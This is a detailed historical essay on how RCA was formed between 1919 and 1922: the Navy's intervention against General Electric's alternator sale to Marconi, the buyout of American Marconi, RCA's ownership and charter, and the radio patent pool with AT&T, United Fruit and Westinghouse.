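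### Two routes to a meeting

The Navy had tried to control sales of the alternator before. In June 1918 Lieutenant Commander George Sweet told Edwards and Alexanderson that the Navy would buy machines only if General Electric promised not to sell any to others in the United States or its possessions without government consent, even after the war. Edwards replied that Federal had been paid for accepting such a restriction, while General Electric would get nothing. Sweet said there would then be no contract.

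By January 1919 Hooper was looking for an American company that could take Marconi's place. AT&T had kept to wired telephones since its radio tests of 1915, so he settled on General Electric, although it had never run a radio service. He told his friend Edwards that he had a "big proposition" in mind and asked him to keep it secret, but Edwards made sure his superiors knew.

In mid-February Hooper warned Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels that a sale to Marconi was likely. He advised Daniels to appoint a senior officer as director of naval communications, because a lieutenant commander could not negotiate with the heads of large companies. Daniels chose Hooper's candidate, Admiral William Bullard, who was commanding American naval forces in the Adriatic. Bullard stopped in Paris on his way home. There he told Daniels, who was attending the peace conference, that he could not support government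 ownership of radio.

Meanwhile, General Electric's senior management was considering a routine Navy request, made on February 25, to borrow Alexanderson to fix the speed control of the German alternator at Sayville. Owen Young, the company's general counsel and a vice president, was inclined to agree, but his colleagues objected to giving the Navy free help now that the war was over. On March 29 Young wrote to Franklin Roosevelt, who was running the Navy Department in Daniels's absence. He mentioned that General Electric was in "active negotiations" to sell Marconi a substantial number of high-power sets, and suggested they talk.

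Aitken reads this letter as notice that the company would sell unless the Navy intervened. He doubts the usual story that the Navy took General Electric by surprise. The letter is good evidence for his view, because a company that wanted to finish the sale quietly had no reason to tell Roosevelt about it. On April 4 Roosevelt asked Young not to reach a final agreement before meeting naval officials, and proposed April 11 for the meeting.

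Within days of Admiral Bullard's return to Washington, Hooper briefed him, then telephoned Edwards and asked for an immediate meeting. The Swedish minister, W. A. F. Ekengren, also hurried to the Navy Department around this time. Sweden wanted a single alternator so that it could communicate with the United States without British help, and Ekengren had just learned that Marconi's order might be filled first.

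### April 8 at 120 Broadway

Young later remembered the meeting as taking place on April 5, Bullard on April 6 and Hooper on April 7. Howeth describes two meetings, one with Young alone on April 7 and a larger one the next day. There was almost certainly only one meeting, and Aitken found letters by two of the General Electric men present that date it to April 8. On the evening of April 7, Bullard and Hooper were on a train to New York, and Hooper spent two hours in the smoking car helping Bullard rehearse his argument.

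Bullard spoke first, to Young, Edwards, company president Edwin Rice, and two other executives. He described how American business messages had been delayed on foreign cables in the Far East. He called for a Monroe Doctrine of wireless, under which Americans would keep control of radio on the continent, and asked the executives, as patriotic Americans, not to sell alternators to either Marconi company.

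Young asked who would buy the alternators if Marconi did not. General Electric had spent heavily on them, Marconi was the only large prospective customer, and General Electric did not like to compete with its own customers. Bullard offered no answer that morning. Hooper later said that they had deliberately left it out because he wanted General Electric to suggest a new company itself.

During the lunch break Bullard took Young aside and told him "as a state secret" that President Wilson had personally asked Bullard to prevent the sale. Young told the chairman of the board, Charles Coffin, who then joined the meeting. By his own account, Hooper repeated the case to Coffin and this time also proposed that General Electric create an American company to buy the alternators and operate the stations. He said the Navy would share its patents, help with concessions abroad, and do what it properly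 could to get the company a monopoly of long-distance radio.

A. G. Davis, General Electric's patent lawyer, recorded the same promises in a letter to Young five weeks later, though he attributed them to Bullard. The letter supports Aitken's account over that of Howeth, who dates the idea of a new company to some days after the meeting.

Hooper wrote in Radio Broadcast that Young had acted out of patriotic duty, "totally regardless of financial considerations". Young's questions suggest that he did consider the finances. General Electric's executives may well have been sincere patriots, but the Navy was also offering them a way out of a frustrating negotiation and a new customer with a protected market. They had suspended talks with Marconi on April 7, before Bullard spoke to them, and formally ended the talks on April 9. Young ordered Edwards's unsent counteroffer destroyed and kept one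 copy for himself.

The decision changed who would own the American end of the system, but it did not keep the alternator out of foreign hands for long. In 1920 General Electric began helping British Marconi install a 200-kilowatt machine at its station in Carnarvon, Wales. By July 1922 Japan was using a 400-kilowatt machine built from General Electric's blueprints, and Poland and Sweden got alternators in 1923 and 1924.

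### The unsigned contract

Soon after the meeting, Young went to Washington to ask what the promised partnership would involve. He said General Electric needed some guarantee before it could raise the money. Hooper thought Young was moving too fast and left the room, citing "a pressing engagement". Drafting had begun nevertheless, and on April 10 the Navy showed Davis a first version by its patent expert, Lieutenant Commander E. H. Loftin.

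Davis understood the Navy to want three arrangements. Amateurs and experimenters could use low-power short waves as freely as their patents allowed. The government would have a monopoly on traffic between ships and the shore, and a private company would have one on long-distance commercial traffic, under government control. A draft of April 11 committed the Navy to urge Congress to give the company a charter with "the sole right" to high-power communication in the United States.

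Howeth dates the completed draft to May 30 and says that it included this promise of a monopoly. Both points seem to be wrong. The last version dates from May 3 and contains no such promise, and Daniels had discussed the contract with General Electric a week before Howeth's date. General Electric had the monopoly clauses removed after Young consulted William McAdoo, a former Treasury Secretary, and McAdoo's law partner. The naval officers had been quite willing to defend the clauses before Congress. Aitken thinks General Electric was wise to remove them, since the word "monopoly" would have caused trouble and the company's alternators and patents would give it most of the same advantage.

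These were the main terms of the last version:

- The company would build and run a chain of stations for international communication. The government would permanently assign it enough wavelengths and protect it from interference.
- The government would transfer its radio patents to the company, including Federal's and the German ones, and keep a licence for its own stations. In return, the company and General Electric would license their radio patents to the government for the same purpose, and both sides would drop claims for past infringement.
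- Neither the company nor General Electric could sell long-distance equipment for use in the United States without the Navy's written consent. The Navy could not refuse a loyal American buyer who would stay free of foreign control. Foreign sales of long-wave equipment and working agreements with foreign companies also needed consent.
- Americans would hold at least 80 percent of the voting stock, and only citizens could work as operators at the company's American stations.
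- A government representative could speak at board meetings on matters affecting the government, but could not vote. Howeth describes this person as a high-ranking naval officer, but the text let the Navy Secretary or the President choose anyone.
- Government messages would go first, up to a tenth of the company's business, at no more than 75 percent of the commercial rate.
- In wartime the government could take over the stations with compensation, and had to return them in good condition when the emergency passed.
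- At any time, the government could buy the company's original long-wave patents and goodwill for $5 million plus a 5 percent royalty, if it also bought the company's other long-wave property at fair value.

The contract was to run until 1945. It gave the government much more control than the licence conditions of the Radio Act of 1912, especially through the veto over sales and the option to buy. But its wartime clause was better for the owner than the 1912 version, which did not specify when the government had to return stations.

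The company would have received less than the list suggests. Nobody had examined the German patents thoroughly, and Hooper had once half-seriously offered $5 for all of them. General Electric did not need Federal's patents to build alternators, although owning them would have kept arcs away from an American competitor. The permanent claim on wavelengths was the valuable part, but it was uncertain because nobody had yet established that a government agency could constitutionally allocate frequencies.

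Roosevelt also removed a passage stating that General Electric had formed the company at the government's suggestion. Bullard, Hooper and the company's executives all asked him to keep it, but he refused. He presumably realised that Daniels, who was still his superior, had never suggested this.

### Daniels refuses

Roosevelt was nevertheless prepared to sign the contract before Daniels came home. When Bullard drafted a cable asking the chief of naval operations, then in Paris, for permission to proceed, Roosevelt advised him to send it only "for information", since a request might cause delay. Davis also urged Bullard to settle the matter before Daniels arrived. A sick and stubborn official on the government's patent board delayed the contract by insisting on reading it carefully.

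Then Hooper, who had not told his chief about the plan, cabled a summary to Admiral Robert Griffin in Europe and asked for instructions. Griffin took the message straight to Daniels, who ordered everyone to wait. General Electric learned of the order around May 12.

Daniels met the company on May 23. He said that the contract had some merit but looked like a monopoly. He still thought the government should own radio, though he doubted that Congress would agree. Howeth reports that Daniels accepted he had full authority to sign, while Aitken reports that he doubted he could sign without the consent of Congress. Aitken's version fits better with what followed, because Daniels said he would do nothing until he had talked to cabinet colleagues and congressional leaders. Congress was already angry that he had bought the Federal and Marconi stations without asking.

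He made no decision for two months. An attempt to get authority through an amendment to the naval spending bill failed. In June Hooper told one of Young's assistants, J. W. Elwood, that Daniels would not approach the House committee until he was sure of its support, and that Bullard's last attempt to persuade him had "practically amounted to a rebuff". On June 16 Young wrote to Bullard that the Navy should either proceed or tell the company it was free to sell, but he got neither answer.

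### The threat over New Brunswick

American Marconi was due to get the New Brunswick station back in March 1920, but the 200-kilowatt alternator there still belonged to General Electric because nobody had paid for it. On July 15, 1919, Young asked Hooper what would happen to the alternator.

According to Elwood's record of the meeting, Hooper said that the Navy would remove the machine and store it at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and that a second alternator meant for the station should stay at the factory. Young objected that this would stop all commercial radio traffic with Europe. Hooper agreed, and added that no other station in the country could do the work. He said Marconi could reinstall its old equipment, but that it was unsuitable for transatlantic traffic and probably could not be made suitable.

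Hooper also raised General Electric's dispute with AT&T over vacuum tube patents. He said that if the government's patent board asked, the Navy would have to say that its interests lay with AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which had promised the government a licence and would forgive unpaid royalties. Young answered that this would automatically cancel the proposed contract.

General Electric had not caused the delay, but Hooper threatened the company instead of pressing Daniels. Aitken's explanation is that Hooper feared the company would go back to Marconi, as Davis was already urging. Without the alternator, the New Brunswick station would be of little use to Marconi, and both companies would have more reason to merge their American radio business. Young had been discussing such a merger with Nally since May. Carrying out the threat would have deprived the country of the transatlantic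 service that Hooper wanted Americans to control.

Young had told Nally in May that General Electric was "practically from a commercial standpoint, paralyzed". He said it dealt with so many government departments that even an office boy or a clerk could stop a deal by telephone. Aitken suspects that Young was partly covering his embarrassment at having broken off the Marconi talks for promises the Navy could not keep. That is probably right, but the pressure was also real. Aitken points out that General Electric could have left the radio business in 1919 without noticeably affecting its earnings. It had much less to gain from selling alternators to Marconi than it could lose by offending a large customer.

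### Did Wilson order it?

Bullard's "state secret" became part of RCA's history. An article in the trade magazine TWICE describes the two officers as "essentially under orders from President Wilson". If so, they had the president's authority for what they did, whatever Daniels thought. But the evidence is mostly recollections, and the later ones are more specific.

Bullard wrote in a naval journal in 1923 that the sale first came to his official attention a few days after he took up his post in Washington. He mentioned neither Wilson nor Hooper. Howeth stresses the word "official", which leaves open whether Bullard had heard something privately in Paris, but an instruction from the President would surely have counted as official. Bullard may also have felt bound to keep the President's secret, but he could have stayed silent without giving a misleading date.

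Cary Grayson, Wilson's doctor, testified in December 1929, as did RCA officials, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Interstate Commerce Committee's *Radio communication*. He said that in March 1919 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, received a telegram at breakfast with Wilson and remarked on the importance of radio. On a drive afterwards, Wilson asked Grayson to remind him that he had an important message for Young about protecting American rights in radio. Grayson's diary does not mention this. Even by his account, the message concerned American radio in general, not a sale of alternators.

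Young first spoke publicly about Wilson's part in 1929 as well, ten years after the event. By then Wilson and Bullard were dead, and Young was trying to persuade sceptical senators that RCA owed its existence to the President. He gave two later versions, which Howeth reprints. In 1937 he told Gleason Archer, who wrote *History of Radio to 1926* (1938), that Bullard had come from Paris at Wilson's direction. By this account, Wilson believed that a country's influence would depend on transport, communications and petroleum, and wanted Young to mobilise the nation's radio resources. In an interview in August 1944, Young again recalled the three fields, but said only that Wilson was "concerned" about America's position and saw a chance of equality with Britain in radio. In that passage Young does not mention an order or any request to himself.

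Young's memory of the three fields is plausible. In February, Walter Rogers, Wilson's communications adviser, had given Wilson a paper on British control of the cables and the promise of radio, and Bullard's words to Young closely resembled it. The resemblance shows that Bullard had picked up the thinking of Wilson's circle in Paris, but not that Wilson knew about General Electric's negotiations.

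Hooper remembered a much vaguer message. By his account, Bullard told him in Washington that Wilson had asked for something to be done about radio, but that neither Bullard nor Grayson knew what. Hooper recalled Bullard saying, "I had no inkling of what it was until I just heard your story." Hooper wanted credit for founding RCA, so he had a motive to minimize Wilson's part. But his version agrees with the one Bullard gave in 1923, and Young himself wrote to Hooper in 1922 that Hooper had been "the initial and inspiring influence".

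Howeth thinks Roosevelt's letter of April 4 shows the Navy was already acting on a directive, probably an oral one. Young's letter of March 29 is a simpler explanation, since Roosevelt was answering it. The order of events also counts against a presidential command. Hooper was planning an American company in January and warned Daniels in February, weeks before the breakfast in Paris. Daniels, who had been in Paris with Wilson, stopped the contract as soon as he heard of it. In July he still said he needed to consult the President, which would have been strange if the President had given such a command.

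Wilson most likely asked Bullard, through Grayson or in person, to look after American interests in radio. Bullard heard about the alternators from Hooper, and at lunch on April 8 he presented Wilson's general request as a specific one about them. Though Young was an experienced negotiator, he never checked Bullard's account, and Aitken suspects he may have found it convenient not to.

### Promises without authority

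Aitken concludes that the officers exceeded their authority. They promoted a policy that Daniels had not approved and that contradicted his own, and they promised privileges that only Congress could grant. Howeth instead blames Daniels for failing to support his subordinates. That criticism is unconvincing because the officers had kept the contract from Daniels and nearly got it signed before he returned.

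The officers had some support from above, however. Daniels had appointed Bullard after hearing Hooper's warning about the sale, and Howeth says Daniels also told Hooper to ask General Electric to delay the sale until Bullard arrived. Roosevelt, as acting secretary, encouraged the later steps. So the officers probably had enough backing to ask for a delay, but not to offer General Electric a monopoly in return for giving up its customer.

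The last meeting with Daniels took place on July 21. He was still worried about monopoly and about his power to grant exclusive rights to government patents. Three days later he again asked Congress to give the Navy control of ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio.

Hooper recalled walking down the corridor with Young after the meeting. Young did not see how General Electric could go ahead without the charter. "You don't need that charter," Hooper told him. Hooper argued that the company had the patents and the alternators, that it would have the stations if it took over the existing ones, and that nobody could catch up in less than two years. He had refused to let Marconi have the same head start. Young agreed at once, and General Electric went on to form the company without a contract, a charter or a guaranteed claim on wavelengths.

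## The purchase of American Marconi and the terms of RCA's founding, 1919 to 1920

General Electric had alternators but no stations or operators, while American Marconi had trained operators and a claim to its high-power stations. Merging the two businesses was an obvious solution. In June 1915, Edward Nally of American Marconi had already proposed that the two companies organise a joint monopoly to make and operate wireless equipment, according to The College of New Jersey's *RCA Timeline*.

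In late April 1919 Nally and David Sarnoff went to the Navy Department and asked Stanford Hooper what was going on. Howeth reports that Hooper said he did not blame the American directors but foreign control had to end. Hooper also said he would advise Owen Young of General Electric to take on American Marconi's staff intact, and he did. Young made the suggestion to Nally on May 12. The American directors were easily persuaded. According to Radio Broadcast, they had been somewhat anxious that most of the stock was in British hands. British Marconi still had to agree.

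### Why the British parent would sell

By the summer of 1919 American Marconi could do little for its parent. It had sold its coastal stations, the Navy still controlled its high-power stations, and it could not get alternators. Its main remaining business was supplying and maintaining radio sets on ships.

Howeth says British Marconi's officials also believed that Congress might forbid foreign control of radio stations on American soil. They had reason to, since a House committee had debated limiting alien shareholding in 1917, and in 1919 naval experts drafted for a Senate subcommittee a bill that would have denied station licences to aliens. In October 1919 American Marconi's president, John W. Griggs, told stockholders that government officials had a "very strong and irremovable objection" to the company because of its British shareholder.

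In Britain, the parent company had also lost out on the first stations of the imperial chain, and the government had not yet settled the company's claims for wartime losses. Godfrey Isaacs, the managing director, needed money and modern transmitters, and General Electric could supply both. But he was not desperate, because he could get arcs or other alternators elsewhere and could sue for compensation if the US government seized the American stations.

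### Five weeks in London

Albert Davis, the head of General Electric's patent department, sailed for London with Nally at the end of July. They first met Isaacs on August 5 and reached an agreement on September 5, so the discussions took one month rather than the "2 months" Howeth gives. Young stayed in New York and followed the talks through coded cables, which often arrived garbled.

Davis offered $5 a share, slightly more than the New York price in May. Isaacs replied that the shares were selling in London for 32 or 33 shillings. He asked why British Marconi had to sell at all. It had already promised the US government not to vote its American Marconi shares, so he saw no reason it could not hold two or three million dollars' worth of stock in the new company.

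Young could not agree to this. On September 2 he cabled that the situation in Washington made it undesirable to buy any interest in American Marconi if the parent kept any stock. General Electric could still abandon the deal and hire its own operators, but if it wanted American Marconi, it had to buy every share the parent owned. This put Isaacs in a strong position. He had demanded £2 a share on August 7. Davis thought he was bluffing, but General Electric eventually paid almost that much.

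| | Price per share |
|---|---|
| New York market, May 12 | About $4.50 |
| Davis's first offer | $5.00 |
| London market in early August, as Isaacs quoted it | $6.72 to $6.93 |
| Isaacs's demand | $8.40 |
| Final price | $8.08 |

The table converts pounds at $4.20, the rate Isaacs proposed. General Electric paid $2,212,738 in cash, or about $6.07 a share, after deducting the £175,000 ($735,000) that British Marconi paid for the use of General Electric's radio patents in the British Empire. The shares themselves therefore cost $2,947,738.

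Isaacs got 96 percent of what he had asked for. Some of the increase since May came from a rising market, but General Electric still paid 17 to 20 percent more than the London price he had quoted. Davis also conceded on the patents. He had first valued them at £7 million, forty times what British Marconi paid.

British Marconi got more than cash. The two sides put the other terms into a longer agreement, which British Marconi and RCA completed in November:

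- British Marconi had exclusive use of both sides' radio patents in most of the British Empire. RCA had a similar position in the United States and, with some exceptions, the rest of the Western Hemisphere.
- Both could compete in most other countries. British Marconi kept China for the time being, along with several European countries where it already had exclusive concessions.
- RCA would sell British Marconi alternators for use in the Empire at cost plus 2.5 percent.
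- The two would each own half of a new company for South America. RCA would choose five of its nine directors and manage it.
- They would send their transatlantic traffic through each other's stations.

In return, British Marconi promised not to acquire shares in RCA before 1945 without RCA's written consent. The agreement removed the parent company as a shareholder but kept it as a partner, supplier and customer, though a much smaller customer than General Electric had expected. It seems to have bought only two alternators.

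Nally also settled the ownership of Tuckerton, which had been unclear since 1914. On September 2 he agreed to buy the station for American Marconi from the French Compagnie Générale de Télégraphie sans Fil. American Marconi would pay two million francs, then at least $30,000 a year for fifteen years. It also received an exclusive American licence to the French company's patents for 25 years.

### How 18 percent could mean control

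General Electric bought 364,826 of American Marconi's two million shares, or 18 percent. Howeth calls these "the controlling shares". The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) also describes American Marconi as controlled by its British parent.

Nally had put the parent's holding exactly 130,000 shares higher, at 494,826, or 25 percent. British Marconi may have sold or transferred that many shares between the two counts, or someone may have miscopied a number. The lower figure is right for September 1919, because it appears in the sale agreement and the parent's proxies that November came to about 365,000.

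By either figure, the parent company was not close to owning a majority, but other British investors also held shares. A list from the autumn of 1919 shows that holders in England, Scotland and Ireland, including the parent, owned at least 1.17 million shares, or about 59 percent. Known holders in the United States owned about a third. Many of the British investors looked to Isaacs for guidance, so he could influence far more votes than his company held. The British majority also explains how Radio Broadcast could say that most of the stock was British-owned.

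American Marconi also depended on its parent's patents, and its transatlantic service needed the parent's stations at the other end. It had no rights to operate outside the United States, and Nally considered it "morally if not legally bound" to stay there.

Nearly all of American Marconi's active directors were Americans, and its British parent had promised not to vote its shares. Naval officers exaggerated when they treated the company as a branch of a British firm, but they were right that it had limited independence. Buying the parent's 18 percent stake did not remove the other British investors, who would become shareholders in RCA.

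### The vote in Jersey City

The parent did not transfer its shares in September, because the sale depended on American Marconi's stockholders approving the merger before January 1, 1920. If the parent and every known American holder voted in favour, their votes would total 1,015,744 shares, or 50.8 percent. A few thousand missing votes could have defeated the plan, so General Electric needed the other British investors, and Isaacs's help to persuade them.

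Isaacs used this to get Nally named RCA's first president. In early September he wrote that he wanted a definite assurance of the appointment before he communicated with the European stockholders. General Electric agreed. When the news reached Washington in October, Young reported "very grave opposition" from executive departments and influential members of Congress, who suspected that Marconi was taking over General Electric's radio business.

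Young had told the critics that Nally would carry out policies set by a board on which General Electric had a large role. He also promised an impartial chairman who would have Washington's confidence, then took the position himself, intending to hold it only temporarily. The officials' suspicion was understandable, but Hooper had recommended keeping the Marconi staff. In 1921, when Young complained that it was hard to make money in long-distance radio, Hooper replied that he had not chosen RCA's management.

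Isaacs remained difficult, sending cables complaining about changes to the plan that General Electric's executives could not understand. Nally suspected him of speculating in American Marconi shares, which had risen to $7.50, but there is no proof. On November 1 Davis told Isaacs through a London lawyer that if the deal failed, Daniels would probably win government ownership and American Marconi would never get its stations back. Daniels disliked the plan for a private company, but his campaign for government ownership gave the British a reason to accept it.

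British Marconi also needed official consent to vote its stock, because of its earlier promise. At Young's request, Admiral William Bullard wrote that he was "entirely in accord" with the company voting for the merger.

On November 20, in Jersey City, stockholders approved the merger, which was meant to free American radio from British influence, by 1,192,092 shares to 6. Most of the votes came from British holders, who owned three quarters of the roughly one million shares for which proxies had arrived by November 14.

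### Who owned RCA

Delaware had chartered RCA on October 17, 1919. The company could issue five million preferred shares with a par value of $5 each and five million common shares with no par value. The preferred shares broadly represented physical property and were to pay a 7 percent dividend, while the common shares represented patents and goodwill. Every share, preferred or common, carried one vote, as the FCC points out.

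American Marconi's shareholders received one preferred and one common share for each old share, and a 25-cent dividend. General Electric, which now owned the parent's old shares, exchanged them at the same rate. It also received two million common shares for its radio patents, including those it would obtain over the next 25 years, and a smaller block of preferred shares for its cash.

Howeth puts that block at 135,174 shares, and others put it at 235,174. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Added to the 364,826 preferred shares from the exchange, it gives General Electric 500,000 shares, with a total par value of $2.5 million. That is exactly what General Electric had paid, with $2,212,738 going to British Marconi and $287,262 to RCA.

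On these figures, the votes at the start were divided as follows:

| | Preferred | Common | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 500,000 | 2,364,826 | 47% |
| Other former American Marconi holders | 1,635,174 | 1,635,174 | 53% |

General Electric was also to receive 304,800 preferred shares as payment for twelve alternators, which would raise its votes to 49 percent. This gave it a much larger stake in RCA than American Marconi's parent had held in that company. By 1922 the entry of other companies had reduced General Electric's share to 25.8 percent, according to the FCC. Smaller holders, most of them former American Marconi stockholders, still had 45.8 percent. By the FCC's figures, General Electric and Westinghouse, another electrical manufacturer, together held only about 41 percent of the preferred shares in 1922. Radio Broadcast was therefore wrong to report that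 the two had furnished most of RCA's $25 million capital, at least if the report referred to the preferred stock.

General Electric and the old American Marconi board each chose four of RCA's eight directors. Under a separate agreement, RCA had to buy its radio equipment from General Electric whenever General Electric could supply it reasonably promptly, and General Electric could sell radio equipment only to RCA or the US government. American Marconi survived as a legal shell to pursue its patent claims, including the one against the government.

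RCA opened for business on December 1, 1919, without a working station. According to Davis, Daniels had ordered the alternators removed from the New Brunswick station and rescinded the order only after General Electric protested. The Navy handed over the high-power stations on March 1, 1920, and RCA began commercial service to Britain the same day. It charged 17 or 18 cents a word (accounts differ), compared with 25 cents by cable. The only change for the former Marconi staff, in a phrase Howeth quotes, was "a different company name on the pay check".

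### The articles and the Navy's representative

Howeth identifies three of RCA's articles of incorporation as important to the government. Only US citizens could be directors or officers. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, and the shares they could vote had to be marked "Foreign Share Certificate". The third article let the government take part in the company's affairs to whatever extent the directors thought advisable.

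The 20 percent limit restricted foreigners' votes but not their share ownership. In the autumn of 1919, investors living abroad, excluding the parent company, held about 850,000 American Marconi shares. If they had all exchanged their shares for RCA stock, they would have held about 28 percent of RCA's first votes. Some may have sold before the exchange, and some were probably American citizens. But a strict limit on ownership could have forced many to sell, and General Electric needed their support for the merger.

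RCA's by-laws said that the company "may permit" a government representative to present the government's views to the board. On January 3, 1920, Nally wrote to President Wilson, inviting him to appoint one. As a reason, Nally cited a provision in the bill drafted for the Senate subcommittee. The bill would have exempted a company from certain restrictions if its by-laws met several conditions, including the one Nally cited, that a naval officer of at least captain's rank could attend and speak at its meetings.

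The Navy nominated Bullard, and Wilson approved him on January 14. Bullard could speak at board and stockholders' meetings but had no vote. The Navy wanted him to raise technical conflicts with its own transoceanic service before RCA spent money on new stations, and to help keep the company in American hands.

Howeth says Bullard attended 29 of the 32 meetings between that date and July 28, 1931. The year must be wrong, because by Howeth's own account Bullard was dead by 1929. It is probably a misprint for 1921, which would mean the board met every two or three weeks, a plausible rate for a new company. RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1923) does not list Bullard among the fourteen directors, which fits his position as an observer.

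Bullard may have had some personal interest in the company. Howeth says that Bullard and Hooper both turned down posts at RCA, but by another account Bullard hoped to succeed Nally as president in 1922 and was disappointed when General James Harbord got the job.

### What the government did not get

RCA was a Delaware corporation, and no act of Congress created it or defined its duties. The government owned no shares, had no vote on the board and could not veto its decisions. The government also had no option to buy the company and no guaranteed discount on government messages, though the unsigned Navy contract would have provided both.

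The rules on citizenship and foreign votes came from RCA's own charter. No contract with the government required the company to keep them, though Congress later wrote similar limits into law. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the government still had the same powers over RCA's stations as over any other licensed station, including the power to take them over in an emergency.

The Navy did not get a licence to RCA's patents either. RCA wanted to use the more than 140 radio patents that the government owned. The Navy would license them to any American company that licensed its own patents in return. Howeth says that RCA refused and the matter went no further.

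RCA's agreement with American Marconi protected private ownership against the government. If any "superior authority" took over RCA, the patent rights that American Marconi had transferred would revert to American Marconi. The same would happen if the government took over RCA's stations in a particular field or territory, except in wartime or a time of public danger. Daniels was still asking Congress for government ownership when the companies signed the agreement. If he had succeeded, the government could have taken RCA's stations but not the Marconi patent rights.

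## The patent pool and the Navy's falling-out with RCA, 1920 to 1923

RCA started out with the best long-distance transmitter of its day but without the right to make the three-element vacuum tube. It had inherited the Fleming patent from American Marconi but still needed AT&T's permission to use Lee de Forest's patents, and AT&T needed RCA's permission in turn. The wartime protection from patent suits did not cover sales to the public. According to Howeth, Edwin Armstrong, who invented the regenerative receiver, testified that nobody could make "any kind of workable apparatus" without using practically every radio invention then known.

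The deadlock mattered most to merchant ships with arc transmitters, many of which the Navy had equipped for the Shipping Board. Most ships still received with a crystal detector. It worked well for spark signals, because the sparks came fast enough to make an audible note, but a continuous wave keyed in Morse produced only clicks and thumps. Reginald Fessenden had invented the solution, heterodyne reception, in which the receiver mixes the incoming wave with one it generates at a slightly different frequency. The operator hears a tone at the difference between the two frequencies. If the signal is at 18,300 hertz and the receiver generates 19,300, the operator hears a 1,000-hertz tone for as long as the sender holds down the key.

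A vacuum tube was the practical way to generate the second wave. Without one, a ship could communicate with the shore but not easily with other ships, which might be the only help nearby in an emergency. Some operators bought tubes in Japan or from makers with doubtful patent rights.

### The Navy's letters

On January 5, 1920, the Navy's engineering bureau sent General Electric and AT&T similar letters dated January 3. Stanford Hooper wrote them, and Captain A. J. Hepburn signed them. Hooper asked for "some agreement between the several holders of pertinent patents" that would put tubes freely on the market, and warned that the shortage was endangering lives at sea.

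The Navy had a motive besides safety. Hooper later told Congress that it had wanted to buy radio equipment without taking responsibility for patent claims, and had suggested that the companies "get together and work it out in some way".

The companies had begun working toward an agreement before the Navy wrote to them. In May 1918 Gerard Swope, then at AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had proposed a jointly owned radio company, with telephone wires reserved for his own firm. On the day the Navy sent its letters, Albert Davis of General Electric gave Owen Young a set of principles for negotiating with AT&T. Aitken concludes that the companies would almost certainly have acted without the Navy, but the letters gave them a useful defence against antitrust charges. AT&T quoted its copy of the letter at length when it announced the agreement that August.

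### General Electric and AT&T

The companies could have satisfied the Navy by letting each other use their tube patents without restriction. Aitken thinks their lawyers could have arranged that in a couple of weeks, and at no antitrust risk. Instead, General Electric and AT&T signed an agreement on July 1, 1920 that divided up the uses of radio. It also covered RCA and Western Electric. These were the main divisions:

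- General Electric and RCA got exclusive rights to use the combined patents for radiotelegraphy, including transoceanic and ship traffic.
- AT&T got telephony by wire and paid radiotelephone service over land.
- RCA could offer transoceanic telephony in cooperation with AT&T, but without exclusive rights.
- General Electric could make broadcast receivers and run broadcasting stations, but it apparently could not make transmitters to go with the receivers.

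AT&T later said it would have preferred an exchange without exclusive rights. General Electric and RCA insisted on exclusive rights for radiotelegraphy, which was then RCA's whole business. The companies described the plan to the Attorney General in May 1920, but he said only that it looked like "a good business arrangement".

Young also wanted AT&T's telephone lines, because RCA had telegraph offices only in New York and Washington. Western Union had about 26,000 offices, but it had a financial interest in the Atlantic cables and would not accept messages marked for radio. It asked for 20 percent of RCA's gross overseas receipts to change its policy, and Young said that share would consume all the profit. Western Union's refusal severely limited RCA's outbound traffic on some routes. In December 1920 RCA received 233,014 paid words from Germany and sent only 80,025. Young and AT&T also failed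 to agree on terms, and RCA had no nationwide service for collecting messages until it reached an agreement with the smaller Postal Telegraph company in 1922.

In August 1920 AT&T agreed to pay $2.5 million in bonds for a million RCA shares, half preferred and half common. AT&T's president had been reluctant to invest, but Young would not exchange patents without a share purchase because he wanted every important company to have a stake in RCA's survival.

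### United Fruit and Westinghouse

United Fruit joined on similar terms in March 1921. The company shipped bananas and owned a chain of radio stations in Central America and the Caribbean. It paid $1 million for 400,000 shares and contributed patents that included an important crystal detector. It also dropped an old lawsuit against American Marconi.

Westinghouse, General Electric's main competitor in electrical machinery, was much harder to bring in. In May 1920 it agreed to form a new company with the owners of Fessenden's old business, which held the heterodyne patent. The International Radio Telegraph Company was to compete with RCA across the Atlantic. Its president, Samuel Kintner, sailed to Europe to find partners, but RCA's Edward Nally had arrived first and was negotiating exclusive traffic agreements. Kintner returned with only a vague promise from Telefunken.

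Hooper had helped Westinghouse get this far because he disliked depending on General Electric for the Navy's equipment and wanted a second supplier. On August 5, 1920, the government licensed its arc and German patents to International in return for the right to use heterodyne reception. That autumn Westinghouse paid Armstrong and his former professor, Michael Pupin, $335,000 for more receiver patents, including the regenerative circuit. It also began broadcasting from its Pittsburgh station, KDKA, to create demand for receivers.

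Neither side could now build the best receivers without the other. On September 2 Young offered 1.4 million RCA shares for International, and Westinghouse refused. Westinghouse took an option on Armstrong's patents on October 5, and by October 10 Young had raised his offer to two million shares. General Electric could probably have bought the patents itself earlier in the year, since Armstrong was short of money for his lawsuits.

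The companies then spent months deciding how to divide the manufacturing. In the final contracts of June 30, 1921, RCA promised to order 60 percent of its patented equipment from General Electric and 40 percent from Westinghouse, apart from types reserved for Western Electric. The split roughly matched the relative size of their electrical businesses. It also fixed each company's share of RCA's orders regardless of quality or price, so RCA's two manufacturers did not have to compete for its business.

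| Company | Joined | Main contribution | Votes in RCA, spring 1921 | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 1919 | Alternator and tube research | 26 to 31% | 60% of RCA's orders |
| AT&T | July 1920 | De Forest's tube patents and $2.5 million | 10% | Wire telephony and paid radiotelephony over land |
| United Fruit | March 1921 | Crystal detector patents and $1 million | 4% | Licences for its own radio business |
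| Westinghouse | June 1921 | Heterodyne and Armstrong's patents | 21% | 40% of RCA's orders |

General Electric's share is uncertain because Aitken's figures for it are inconsistent. The lower one matches the figure for 1922 in the Federal Communications Commission's 1941 report.

### Tubes with conditions

The agreement with AT&T made RCA the only lawful seller of three-element tubes to the public until the Fleming patent expired in November 1922. RCA refused to sell them to rival communications companies. The Navy had asked for an agreement so that every ship could get tubes, but RCA also refused to sell to shipowners who did not buy or lease its equipment or pay for its maintenance service.

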